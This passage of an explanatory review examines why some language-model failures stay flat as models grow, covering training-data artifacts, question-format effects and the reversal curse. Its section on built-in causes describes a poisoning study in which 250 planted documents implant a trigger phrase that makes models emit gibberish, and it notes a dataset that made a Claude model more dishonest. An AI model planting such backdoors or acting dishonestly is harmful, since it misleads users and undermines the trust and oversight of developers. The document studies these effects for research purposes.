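For example, Tülu 3 sometimes answers a question about language with computer code if the question uses formal vocabulary. TURF linked 831 of the 1,000 retrieved descriptions to questions with "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary". The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. This correlation suggests a possible cause, but researchers have to change the data to test it.

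### The false-invention questions

Murray and colleagues traced a failure in which Tülu 3 denies true facts to its training data. One of the training datasets, coconot, has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to point out users' mistakes. About 250 of them are questions about when somebody invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the training answer is that they didn't. If a user asks when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the trained model also answers that he didn't.

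Two rules fit those 250 items equally well: rejecting the premise if it is false, and rejecting it whenever the question has this form. No item in the set has a true premise, so none counts against the second rule.

In the ablations, Murray and colleagues varied the number of these items in the training data, along with the number of new items in which the premise was true and the answer accepted it. Models denied true facts less often when trained on fewer of the original items or more of the new ones. In the comparisons with and without coconot, the models still rejected over 90% of the false claims, so they had no general trouble telling true claims from false ones. Removing all of coconot also lowered the background rate of denials, so the 250 original items weren't the only source of the problem. The rest of the dataset had made the model more likely to deny claims in general.

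The ablation for "I hope it is correct" gave a cleaner result. Models fine-tuned on data without the phrase never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source. When Murray and colleagues mixed problems with and without the phrase, how often models used it varied with the mixture, as the loss formula predicts.

Both failures therefore come at least largely from the training data. The prompt's format can also contribute, because training data can create a tendency that only some prompts trigger. Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 2+5=7 in all 20 trials when the question was "Is 2+5=7?" and in none when it was "Isn't 2+5=7?" or "2+5=7?". Tülu 3 denied fewer true inventions when other exchanges came before the question, even if those exchanges were themselves examples of denial.

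### Three sizes of Tülu 3

Ai2 released Tülu 3 in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All three used the same data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and their later training stages were very similar. This makes the family unusually good for testing whether a behavior learned from the data persists in larger models.

Murray and colleagues compared the three sizes on three other habits that they had found in the data:

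- giving very short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian
- replying with bare code, without an introduction, when a prompt contains "Write a Python function"
- using a particular solution format when a maths problem comes with a character's backstory

For each habit, Murray and colleagues took ordinary questions, added the cue and measured how much more often the behaviour appeared. For instance, they translated simple questions from English into Malay to measure how much the language alone shortened the answers. Models of all three sizes had clearly learned all three habits. The researchers saw no obvious pattern with size, except that the 8-billion-parameter model was the most consistently overfit to the cues.

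This is good evidence that a fifty-fold increase in size doesn't remove such habits, but weaker evidence that they are flat. Finding "no obvious pattern" across three sizes doesn't show that any change is smaller than a stated margin, and the result for the smallest model suggests that increasing size may help a little. Later training also complicates the comparison. At 8 billion parameters, preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some habits and weakened others in ways that Murray and colleagues couldn't predict.

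The ablations and the size comparison also covered different habits. Murray and colleagues changed the training data for the false denials and the closing phrase, but compared model sizes on the three habits above. So none of the five has both a demonstrated data cause and a measured size trend. The results could plausibly carry over, since all five habits pair a simple cue with a behaviour, but nobody has shown that the 405-billion-parameter model would stop denying true inventions after the same change to its data.

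Murray and colleagues also take the failures they found in commercial models as a sign that scale doesn't solve the problem, but their results for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models are less clear. When they searched for unwarranted denials, 52% of the final outputs were failures for Haiku, 39% for Sonnet and 9% for Opus, the most capable of the three. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of these models or their training data, so size, data or something else could explain the difference.

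### Causes that researchers built in

Another way to link data to a flat trend is to plant the cause in the training data of models of several sizes. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text to make a model produce gibberish after a particular phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough to implant the behaviour and 100 were not.

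The larger models had also trained on much more ordinary text, because each model's training data was scaled to about 20 tokens per parameter. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the share had mattered, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest. Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of ordinary text, and this made little difference either.

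The number of documents probably matters more than their share because ordinary text hardly ever contains the phrase. Adding more ordinary text makes the phrase rarer in training, but gibberish still follows it nearly every time it occurs, so the model only needs to see the pairing often enough to learn it. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution that does occur. Diluting the closing phrase in Tülu 3 did work, but there the added examples contained the cue (a two-part problem) without the closing phrase, so they reduced the phrase's share among examples with the cue, which is the share that matters.

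Even this trend is flat only when measured by whether the attack succeeded, which it did at every model size. Near the minimum number of planted documents, its effect was weaker in the smallest model. Anthropic, which took part in the study, published charts of how much the phrase raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the output is. An increase of 50 already means visibly degraded text. With 250 planted documents, the increase at the end of training was about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 520 for the others. With 500, all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460.

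The experiment shows that faulty data can cause a failure that doesn't weaken as models grow, even when those data make up a far smaller share of the training set. We can't infer from it how many naturally occurring flat failures arise this way. Souly and colleagues planted a simple behaviour with an unmistakable cue, and didn't test whether it survives realistic post-training. Anthropic says it's unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours.

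Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues built a subtler cue into fine-tuning data in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025). They wrote 21,606 examples that link two things, such as a person and an occupation or a place and a country, and gave each kind of link its own sentence pattern. They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, another open family from Ai2, and tested each model on familiar links in their usual pattern and in a pattern from a different subject area. The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned models.

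| Parameters | Usual pattern | Another area's pattern | Drop | Reworded, same area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.84 |

The drop is about as large at 13 billion parameters as at 1 billion. Larger models do much better in the last column, where the question keeps its meaning but has a new sentence structure. So they handled new wording better in general but relied on the misleading pattern as much as the smaller models did. However, Shaib and colleagues deliberately kept the wording neutral, with phrases like "shares an established relationship with", so the sentence pattern was one of the few clues to what kind of answer was wanted. A model that used it was learning something useful about its training data.

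Fine-tuning data can also have effects that nobody would guess from reading the data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dataset meant to teach business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Ye and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to search automatically for such datasets and collected 6,575. When they fine-tuned five other models on each dataset, 72% of the datasets produced their side effect in all five models, and 82% produced it in a 14-billion-parameter model. They conclude that the effects are "largely properties of the data". However, they counted any statistically significant rise in the behaviour, so the effect usually appears in a larger model but may not be equally strong there.

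### When a larger model can learn the intended rule

The main objection to all this is that a larger model might work out the rule its developers had in mind. Whether training favours that rule depends on the examples in which the rule and the misleading cue disagree. Suppose they make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a set of yes/no training examples, and the intended rule is always right. A model that uses only the cue can do no better than an average loss of

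$$-(1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \ln \varepsilon$$

while a model that has learned the intended rule can get its loss down to zero. With 10% counterexamples, the difference is 0.33. With 1% it is 0.06, and with none it is zero, so the training loss doesn't distinguish the rules at all. The 250 false-invention items are a case of the last kind.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) shows that a larger model can help overcome a shortcut when the training data includes counterexamples. Chou and Hoang trained tiny transformers to say whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even. In 90% of the training examples, the largest number alone gave the right answer. They tested the models only on examples where this shortcut fails. Of 30 two-layer models with two attention heads, 23 reached a perfect score at some point in training. Only 1 of 30 one-layer models with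 two heads did, and the rest mostly kept using the shortcut.

They suggest that the two-layer models learn the shortcut first, after which the examples the shortcut gets right produce almost no training signal. The remaining signal comes from the counterexamples and pushes the models towards the true rule. Their measurements fit this account, but they haven't tested it by intervening.

Models can fail to learn the true rule even when the data contain enough evidence for it. When Chou and Hoang made the shortcut right only half the time, and so worthless, none of the 30 two-layer models with two heads learned the true rule, though a third of the simplest one-layer models did. By the formula above, the true rule's advantage is greatest when the shortcut is worthless, so how training unfolds matters as well as what the data contain.

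Earlier work on real language found a similar dependence on counterexamples. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, sentences that share most of their words usually do follow from each other, but 727 of the 393,000 examples clearly break this pattern. On a test made of such exceptions, BERT scored 62.5% with 110 million parameters and 71.4% with 340 million. When Tu and colleagues removed the training examples that most strongly contradicted the pattern, most of the models fell to nearly 50%, the score expected from guessing. The largest model trained on the most text did slightly better. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause a similar drop.

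The number of counterexamples a model needs also depends on how subtle the rule is. Tu and colleagues' second test was on recognizing paraphrases. Its training data had 247 counterexamples, and the differences in meaning were finer. The larger BERT scored 40.1% and the smaller one 36.1%, both worse than guessing.

When fine-tuning data fit two rules equally well, pretraining can sometimes lead a model to prefer one of them. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) describes an experiment with 20 tasks in which a grammatical feature and a surface feature predicted the training labels equally well. Versions of the RoBERTa model could detect the grammatical features after little pretraining, but needed far more before they preferred them to the surface ones. The standard version, pretrained on about 30 billion words, preferred the grammatical features fairly often. More pretraining text shifted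 the preference, so it was also an effect of data, but of the pretraining data rather than the fine-tuning data. Swapping the fine-tuning data between models can help to separate the effects of the two stages, as in the experiments on cognitive biases described later.

### What captions leave out

Training data can also cause failures by leaving information out. People who caption photographs rarely mention what any viewer can see, so they are more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the people in the picture. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why vision-language models do badly at counting, spatial relations, negation and the order of events. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, express a spatial relation visible in the image. By comparison, 3.2%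 contain the word "black".

The open models they tested scored 54 percentage points below people on average. Adding training images or parameters helped so little that, by their extrapolation, matching people would take an impractical number of either. A larger collection of ordinary captions has the same gaps because the people writing them have the same habits.

This seems to conflict with the planted-documents result. A tenth of a percent of two billion captions is about two million examples, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250. The difference probably lies in what the model has to learn. A planted phrase looks the same every time, while, as Kamath and colleagues point out, "before a game" and "before an exam" describe scenes with little in common. The number of examples therefore has to be judged against the difficulty of the pattern, and a skill that seems too rare in the data may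 just as well be too hard for the model to learn, or to learn with its training objective. Other researchers do blame the objective, which for many of these models only requires picking an image's caption out of a batch of mostly unrelated ones.

Kamath and colleagues' best evidence for their explanation comes from changing the captions. When the people or models captioning the same set of photographs received more detailed instructions, they mentioned number and position two to three times as often. Annotators also included negation and the order of events when the instructions were written to elicit them, and fine-tuning on captions of this kind improved the models' performance.

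## The case that flat failures come from the question format

A model can have a skill and still fail a test of it, because the test also requires it to understand the prompt and to answer in the form that the scoring expects. If models of every size fail to meet those extra requirements, scores will be flat even though the larger models are better at the task itself.

A simple formula shows when this can happen. Suppose a model copes with the format on a fraction $h$ of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. If it would score $s$ with no such obstacle, its actual score is

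$$hs + \frac{1-h}{4}$$

When $h$ is close to zero at every model size, the score stays at 25% however much $s$ grows. Otherwise, the score rises with $s$ unless $h$ falls as models grow. A format can therefore flatten a trend if none of the tested models can handle it or if larger models handle it less well, and there is some evidence of both.

### One question, two ways of scoring it

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, illustrates the two usual formats with a question about what Earth's core is mostly made of. In symbol-based multiple choice, the prompt lists four options (A. basalt, B. iron, C. magma, D. quartz) and ends with "Answer:", and the scoring compares the probabilities the model gives to the four letters. In cloze scoring, the prompt leaves out the options, and the scoring compares the probabilities of "basalt", "iron",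 "magma" and "quartz" as continuations. The model is right if it favours "B" in the first format or "iron" in the second.

Answering by letter takes an extra step, because the model has to match its answer, such as iron, to a letter, such as B. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson and Wingate (2022) named this step symbol binding and found that models varied greatly in their ability to do it. A model that can't do it will score about 25% no matter what it knows about Earth. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) includes questions that need almost no knowledge, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" A model that picks the wrong letter for this question probably has trouble matching answers to letters.

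Cloze scoring avoids the extra step but has problems of its own. Long answers get low probabilities, since every additional token multiplies in another number below one. Testers compensate by dividing the log-probability by the answer's length, or by checking how much the question raises the answer's probability:

$$\ln \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid u)}$$

Here $a$ is the answer, $q$ is the question and $u$ is a prompt containing only "Answer:". Neither correction helps with an option like "none of the above", because the model's input never includes the other options.

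The choice of format can change a trend as well as a score. On a public leaderboard that used cloze scoring, Llama 2 scored 53.1% on ARC-Challenge at 7 billion parameters and 59.4% at 13 billion. Gu and colleagues report whichever format suits each model better, which was cloze for the smaller model (54.2%) and letters for the larger one (67.3%). The gain from size is then 13 points instead of 6, partly because the two scores come from different formats. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's report on its OLMo 2 models, follows the same practice on most of its multiple-choice tests. This is a sensible way to find out what each model knows, but it makes the effect of size harder to see.

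### A flat trend that the format created

*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on 22 models with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters. One of its eight benchmarks was HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible of four continuations of a short description. The table gives the accuracy in percent of six base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. The examples are solved questions added to the prompt.

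| Base model | Letters, no examples | Letters, five examples | Cloze, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 25.1 | 25.5 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 25.1 | 40.4 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 25.2 | 56.1 | 78.5 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 25.3 | 43.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral Nemo, 12 billion | 25.2 | 49.5 | 80.0 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 25.2 | 81.6 | 81.0 |

Scores in the first column stay flat as model size increases. In the last column, the same models choose the right continuation 63% to 81% of the time, and larger models do better in both families. The flat trend therefore comes from the question format.

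The scores in the first column are also too similar to come from guessing. On HellaSwag's 10,042 questions, independent guessers would typically score about 0.4 points above or below 25%, but these six scores are all within 0.15 points of each other. The models probably give the same letter almost every time, so each gets the share of questions for which that letter is right.

These models can answer by letter on other tests. Mistral Small scores 78% by letter on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. Lee and colleagues suggest that cloze scoring suits HellaSwag because pretraining teaches models to continue text. The wording of the prompts may also contribute. Lee and colleagues' MMLU prompts start with "Question:" and end with "Answer:", while their HellaSwag prompts start with "Context:", end with "Completion:" and don't include an instruction to choose an option. The HellaSwag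 prompt in *OLMES* adds the instruction "Choose the best continuation:". Post-training removes the problem only for the largest of the six models. With no examples in the prompt, the post-trained version of Mistral Small scores 86% on HellaSwag by letter, while the post-trained versions of the other five score between 25% and 54%.

Adding examples turns the flat trend into a rising one, much as a single example changed the shape of several trends on the prize tasks. But the smallest model stays near 25% even with ten examples. Small models whose training runs differ only in random seed can also differ in whether they learn to use the letters, as a later section describes.

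Cloze scoring can hide a skill just as thoroughly. On CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge, the Qwen3 base models' scores when answering by letter rise from 59% at 0.6 billion parameters to 87% at 14 billion. Their cloze scores without examples stay between 27% and 32% at all five sizes and don't improve beyond 1.7 billion parameters. Averaged over all 22 models, letter scores are 36 points higher than cloze scores on ARC-Challenge and 36 points lower on HellaSwag. A flat trend in either format alone is therefore weak evidence that the skill doesn't improve with scale.

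The format can also produce a false inverse trend. When Qwen3 base models answer HellaSwag questions by letter without examples, the 4-billion-parameter model scores 57% and the 8-billion-parameter model scores 29%. With one example, they score 78% and 84%.

Lee and colleagues also argue that choosing the format separately for each question reveals more hidden skill. They trained a small classifier to make the choice, and it raised the smallest Llama model's HellaSwag score from 62.7% to 71.8%. This gain is doubtful evidence of hidden skill, because the classifier's input includes the position of the right answer. For example, if the model always answers "A" in the letter format, the classifier can learn to choose that format whenever the right answer is A and cloze scoring otherwise. That alone would produce a score of about $25 + 0.75 \times 62.7 = 72\%$, even if the model had no skill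 that cloze scoring missed.

### Stuck at 20%

The cause is harder to establish when researchers have tried only one format. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) tested two older families of base models: Meta's OPT, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and Pythia, with 70 million to 6.9 billion. The main test was 250 four-option MMLU questions on high-school mathematics, college mathematics and abstract algebra. Accuracy stayed between 19.2% and 20.4%, or 48 to 51 right answers, at every size. Yet the OPT models' loss on these questions fell from 3.1 to 2.1, and their accuracy on a separate arithmetic test rose from 2.4% to 31%. The experiments date from January 2024, and both families are far weaker than current models.

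Random guessing would give 62.5 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8. A single score of 50 or lower would occur about 4% of the time, but guessing makes it much harder to explain how models of so many sizes could all land within three questions of each other. A shared preference for one letter would explain it, as on HellaSwag. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the right answers in MMLU are spread evenly over the four letters. However, in roughly one in five random samples of 250 questions, at least one letter would be right 51 times or fewer. A shared preference for short options, or for particular tempting mistakes, could have the same effect.

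Marín also infers a systematic bias, but interprets it as a sign that the models may have learned statistical patterns that match the benchmark's structure instead of usable knowledge. Marín thinks the similar results in both families suggest an architectural limit, but acknowledges that other designs might not share it and that the mechanism is unknown.

It also describes the larger models as more confident in their wrong answers, but the falling loss doesn't show that. According to the paper's formula, the loss is the average negative log-probability of the right answer, so a drop from 3.1 to 2.1 means the right answer's typical probability rose from about 4.5% to 12%. If the answers were letters, a model that knew no mathematics but expected one of the four letters would give each a 25% probability, for a loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Even the best OPT model did worse than this. It may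 only have become better at expecting a letter, and a model that can't use the format would improve in the same way.

The paper doesn't give the prompt, state whether the models answered by letter, or report results from a second scoring method. In an experiment that swapped attention patterns between two of the OPT models, the models scored 50% and 44% on MMLU before the swap, not 20%. Those scores are consistent with a sample of only 16 questions, so chance may explain part of the difference, but the questions or the scoring may also have differed.

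### What harder formats usually do

Earlier work gives some reason to suspect that the question format causes Pythia's flat failures. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrowed an idea from research on children, who may fail a task because they don't understand the question or can't keep all of it in mind. They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four skills, each in a harder and an easier format.

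The grammar test used pairs like "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the easier format, the model was correct if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In the harder format, the model was asked which sentence was more grammatical and scored by comparing the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2". Models generally did better in the easier format, and in most model families the difference shrank as size increased. The interaction between size and format was statistically significant for three of the four skills.

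A difficult format usually hurts small models most, which makes the benefit of size look larger than it is. That counts against format as a general explanation of flat failures. A difficult format flattens the trend only if even the largest model tested can't handle it, which seems to have happened with Pythia. When asked directly about grammar, the Pythia models scored close to chance (50%) at every size from 1 to 12 billion parameters. Hu and Frank speculate that the reason is Pythia's comparatively small training set. But the two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, also stayed near chance despite training on trillions of tokens.

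An easier format can overstate a model's ability. One problem in the study says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but many people first think of $3. When Hu and Frank compared only the correct and intuitive answers to problems of this kind, the small models gave slightly higher probability to the correct ones. But those models gave much higher probability to other, stranger answers, so a correct choice between the two options was poor evidence that they could solve the problem.

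### Models below a threshold

The OPT and Pythia models may have been too weak for the mathematics questions. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text and tested them repeatedly during training. On MMLU, all three stayed near 25% until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Models with the same loss scored about the same regardless of size.

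They describe this with a threshold $\eta$. Above it, a model does no better than chance. Below it, the score improves as the loss falls. With the number of training tokens fixed, the Chinchilla formula for a model with $N$ parameters reduces to

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ combines the two terms that don't depend on size, and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. Setting $L(N)$ equal to $\eta$ gives the size at which the score starts to rise:

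$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

A test that covers only smaller models will show a flat trend. The formula also implies that the trend will be flat at every size if there is too little training text to bring $L_\infty$ below $\eta$. Du and colleagues trained another 28 models of up to 6 billion parameters on 33 to 500 billion tokens, and all of them remained near chance on MMLU. Pythia's 300 billion tokens fall within that range, and even its largest model never beat chance on MMLU.

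The threshold of 2.2 isn't comparable to the loss of 2.1 in *Capability Ceilings*, because the threshold is an average loss on training text and the 2.1 is a loss on test questions. Du and colleagues also warn that pretraining losses aren't directly comparable between models trained on different text.

Du and colleagues' results suggest that format wasn't the only obstacle for their models. RACE, a reading test, also uses multiple-choice questions with examples in the prompt, but scores on it improved from the start of training. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems for which the model writes out its answer, scores stayed flat until loss fell to about the level where MMLU scores began to rise. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty explains the difference, since RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer.

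The scoring rule didn't create the flat stretch either. The researchers rescored MMLU with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to the four options, so lower is better. Always giving the same letter a probability of 100% scores 1.5 on average, and giving each letter 25% scores 0.75. Neither strategy requires reading the question. Before the threshold, the models' Brier scores improved only towards 0.75, so the improvement wasn't evidence of knowledge. The falling loss in *Capability Ceilings* may also not reflect a gain in knowledge.

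A threshold alone doesn't explain scores below chance. The models would also have to share a preference among the options, which they might fall back on when they don't know the answer. Counting how often each OPT model chose each letter would reveal such a preference, and shuffling the options would show whether the score depends on it. Cloze scoring of the same 250 questions would test the format explanation. If scores rose with model size, the original format had hidden some skill. If they stayed flat, the threshold explanation would become more likely, although cloze scoring can hide skills too.

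The architectural explanation looks the weakest of the three. Like OPT and Pythia, Qwen3's smallest base model is a decoder-only transformer that predicts the next token. It has 0.6 billion parameters, a fiftieth as many as the largest OPT model, yet it scores 51% on MMLU as a whole when answering by letter. The comparison isn't exact, because mathematics is only part of MMLU, but such a small model couldn't score this high if this general design were what kept OPT near 20%.

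### Shorter answers from larger models

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, claims that large models write longer answers than they need to and make mistakes along the way, and that this problem gets worse with size.

Hakim tested 31 models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. Small models did better on average than large ones on 115 of the problems (7.7%) and worse on 715. Seven models then answered the 115 problems again, both with ordinary prompts and with prompts that asked for brief answers, such as a maximum of 50 words for mathematics problems.

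The brief prompts raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 points, from 40.2% to 66.5%, and lowered the small models' accuracy by 3.1 points. The median length of the large models' answers fell from 197 tokens to 78. When the prompts allowed no explanation, the large models scored 61.7%, so some reasoning apparently helped.

The table gives the small models' lead over the large ones in percentage points. A negative number means that the large models were ahead.

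| Benchmark | Problems selected | Lead, ordinary prompt | Lead, brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |

These are inverse failures, but the same mechanism could produce a flat trend if the harm from long answers happened to cancel the benefit of size. Hakim concludes that the large models had the ability all along and that the ordinary prompts concealed it. The improvement is large enough that the prompt very likely had some effect, but it is less certain how much of the improvement came from shorter reasoning.

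One explanation is the selection effect that also weakened the step-by-step results for vision-language models. Hakim chose the 115 problems because small models had beaten large ones on them, so the gap would probably have narrowed after any rewording, even one that had nothing to do with length. Hakim didn't test one of that kind for comparison. But selection should also have made the small models do worse under a new prompt, and they lost only 3.1 points, which suggests that selection isn't the whole explanation.

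The reversals are also based on very few problems. On GSM8K, the large models lead by 7.7 percentage points, or one problem out of 13.

The choice of models is another weakness. The paper defines large models as those with at least 70 billion parameters and counts 11 of them, but its list of the 31 models contains only four that big. Two of the four "large" models in the follow-up have only 32 and 67 billion parameters, and the paper's two lists of the seven models don't match. Hakim chose the large models partly because they showed the effect strongly, and therefore calls the overall reduction in the gap an upper bound.

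The most serious problem is the grading. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the ordinary prompt gives the question and then "Answer:", without asking for an option letter. The grading program marks an answer wrong if it finds no option letter. The brief prompt asks for "just the letter and ONE sentence explanation". A model that correctly answered "iron" in a full sentence could therefore fail with the ordinary prompt and pass with the brief one, even if its reasoning was equally good. Answers were also limited to 512 tokens, which could cut off the longest ones before they reached a conclusion.

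Hakim checked 200 random answers by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. This is good evidence that the program is reliable across the benchmarks as a whole, but weaker evidence for these 115 problems, because misread answers would be concentrated among the apparent failures of large models.

BoolQ fits this suspicion. Its ordinary prompt already asks the model to answer with only "Yes" or "No", so the brief prompt doesn't make the answer easier to grade, and the gap didn't shrink. Hakim explains this differently, arguing that BoolQ requires the model to combine information from several sentences and that longer answers help with this. A prompt that asks for a letter but allows an answer of any length would help decide between the two explanations, as would having people regrade the original long answers by their content.

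Both explanations count as format causes, since the weights didn't change, but they have different consequences. If long reasoning causes large models to make mistakes, people who use them get wrong answers, whereas if the grading program missed correct answers, only the scores were wrong.

### If the right prompt fixes it, is it still a failure?

A model that needs a special prompt still fails most users, who ask questions in ordinary words and have no way of knowing that a 50-word limit would have produced a better answer.

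This objection applies to Hakim's results if the long answers really were wrong. The proposed remedy is to match the prompt to the size of the model and the type of problem, but that requires first identifying the problems that need it, which Hakim did with the answer key. The follow-up didn't test the brief prompts on the other 1,370 problems, so we don't know whether always telling large models to be brief would do more good than harm.

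The objection is weaker against the HellaSwag result, because few people use a base model by listing four continuations and reading off the probabilities of the letters. Hu and Frank advise researchers to choose a format that suits the test's purpose. A test of how well a product serves its users should use ordinary prompts and count every wrong answer. To find out whether a model has a skill, it makes more sense to remove as many unrelated obstacles as possible.

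Even when the failure matters to users, how to repair it depends on its cause. If a brief prompt is enough, the developer can add a standing instruction or change the post-training, without needing a larger model or more mathematics in the pretraining text. Hakim suspects that the long answers come from post-training, where human raters tend to reward thoroughness and larger models may learn to be more thorough. Nobody has tested this by retraining the models. If it is right, the failure also has a data cause, and the brief prompt only works around it.

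## The case that flat failures mark a limit of the model

If a failure is as common in large models as in small ones, they may all lack something that more parameters of the same kind can't supply. Marín suspected this of the flat mathematics scores in OPT and Pythia. It could happen in three ways:

- The models have too few parameters to store the facts or carry out the procedure that the task needs.
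- Their architecture can't carry out the operation, or makes it very hard to learn.
- Their training objective never rewards the operation, although the architecture could carry it out.

A shortage of parameters doesn't easily explain a flat trend, since adding parameters should help. It can explain one only if even the largest model tested is too small, like the models that Du and colleagues found stayed at chance on MMLU. A fault in the architecture or the objective fits better, since models in a family usually share both. A fault in the objective is a weaker kind of limit, though, because different training could remove it without changing the architecture.

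### The reversal curse

The main example is the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A is B" in training often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", so the facts could not have been in any model's pretraining data.

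They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on three groups of 30 facts, with many wordings of each. One group always gave the name first and another always gave the description first. The third gave each fact in both orders, to help the models learn that such facts are reversible. For facts with the description first, the 175-billion-parameter model scored 96.7% on questions in the same order and 0.1% on reversed questions. For facts with the name first, it scored 50.0% and 0.0%.

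A model that scores zero may still have partly learned the answer, so Berglund and colleagues also checked whether training had made the correct name more probable than a random one. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, spanning a 500-fold range from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with three training runs each. None of the 12 runs showed a significant difference, and in 11 of them the correct name was slightly less probable than the random one.

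The same pattern appeared in Llama 1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, trained on instructions about how to answer particular questions. When an instruction gave the question before the answer, the models followed it over 80% of the time. When it gave the answer first, they scored below 7%, which is probably no better than chance.

Yet GPT-3 models of every size could reverse a fact in the prompt. After three worked examples, they scored 100% in nearly every case, and the smallest model's worst score was 96.7%. The models fail when they have to retrieve a fact from their weights in an order they didn't learn, so the limit is on what they learn from training text.

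The evidence from real facts is harder to interpret. GPT-4 could name 79% of the parents of 1,000 celebrities. When Berglund and colleagues asked it for the children of those parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. But they had selected pairs that GPT-4 could already answer in one direction, and they didn't know how often each order appeared in its training text. GPT-4's post-training may also have made it less likely to identify people, but Llama 1 models without such training showed a similar gap.

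### Facts that appear in one order

The simplest explanation is that the training text gives many facts in only one order. Adding the other order does remove the failure. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, trained models on invented pairs of keys and values. The models scored 0% on reverse queries, but solved the task once the training data also included the pairs with key and value swapped.

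Swapping can teach models false inferences, because "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply "Bob likes Alice". In a version of the task with one-way relations, models trained on swapped text drew the wrong inference 44% of the time, until Kitouni and colleagues marked the swapped passages with special tokens. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes the related point that, in testing, failing to reverse a statement isn't an error if the reversed version doesn't follow from the original.

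Supplying the reversed facts also gives the model the answers, so it doesn't show that the model can work them out. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, avoided this problem by adding only statements that are true by definition. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented marriages, using items like these:

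- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

None of these directly states who Bob's wife is, but the model answered about half of such questions correctly. The same model scored about zero after training only on statements like "The husband of Alice is Bob". Since its size, architecture and objective hadn't changed, the failure was at least partly due to the data.

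The remedy is fragile. When Ma and colleagues replaced the second item with "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse the facts, and about 60% of the time it said that Bob's wife was Bob. Success also depended on the length of the names. When the names were one-token numbers, the model was right nearly 100% of the time, but with three-token names it was right only 10% of the time.

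### What next-token prediction rewards

Kitouni and colleagues blame the training objective. The probability of seeing two names together can be written in either order:

$$p(A, B) = p(A)\,p(B \mid A) = p(B)\,p(A \mid B)$$

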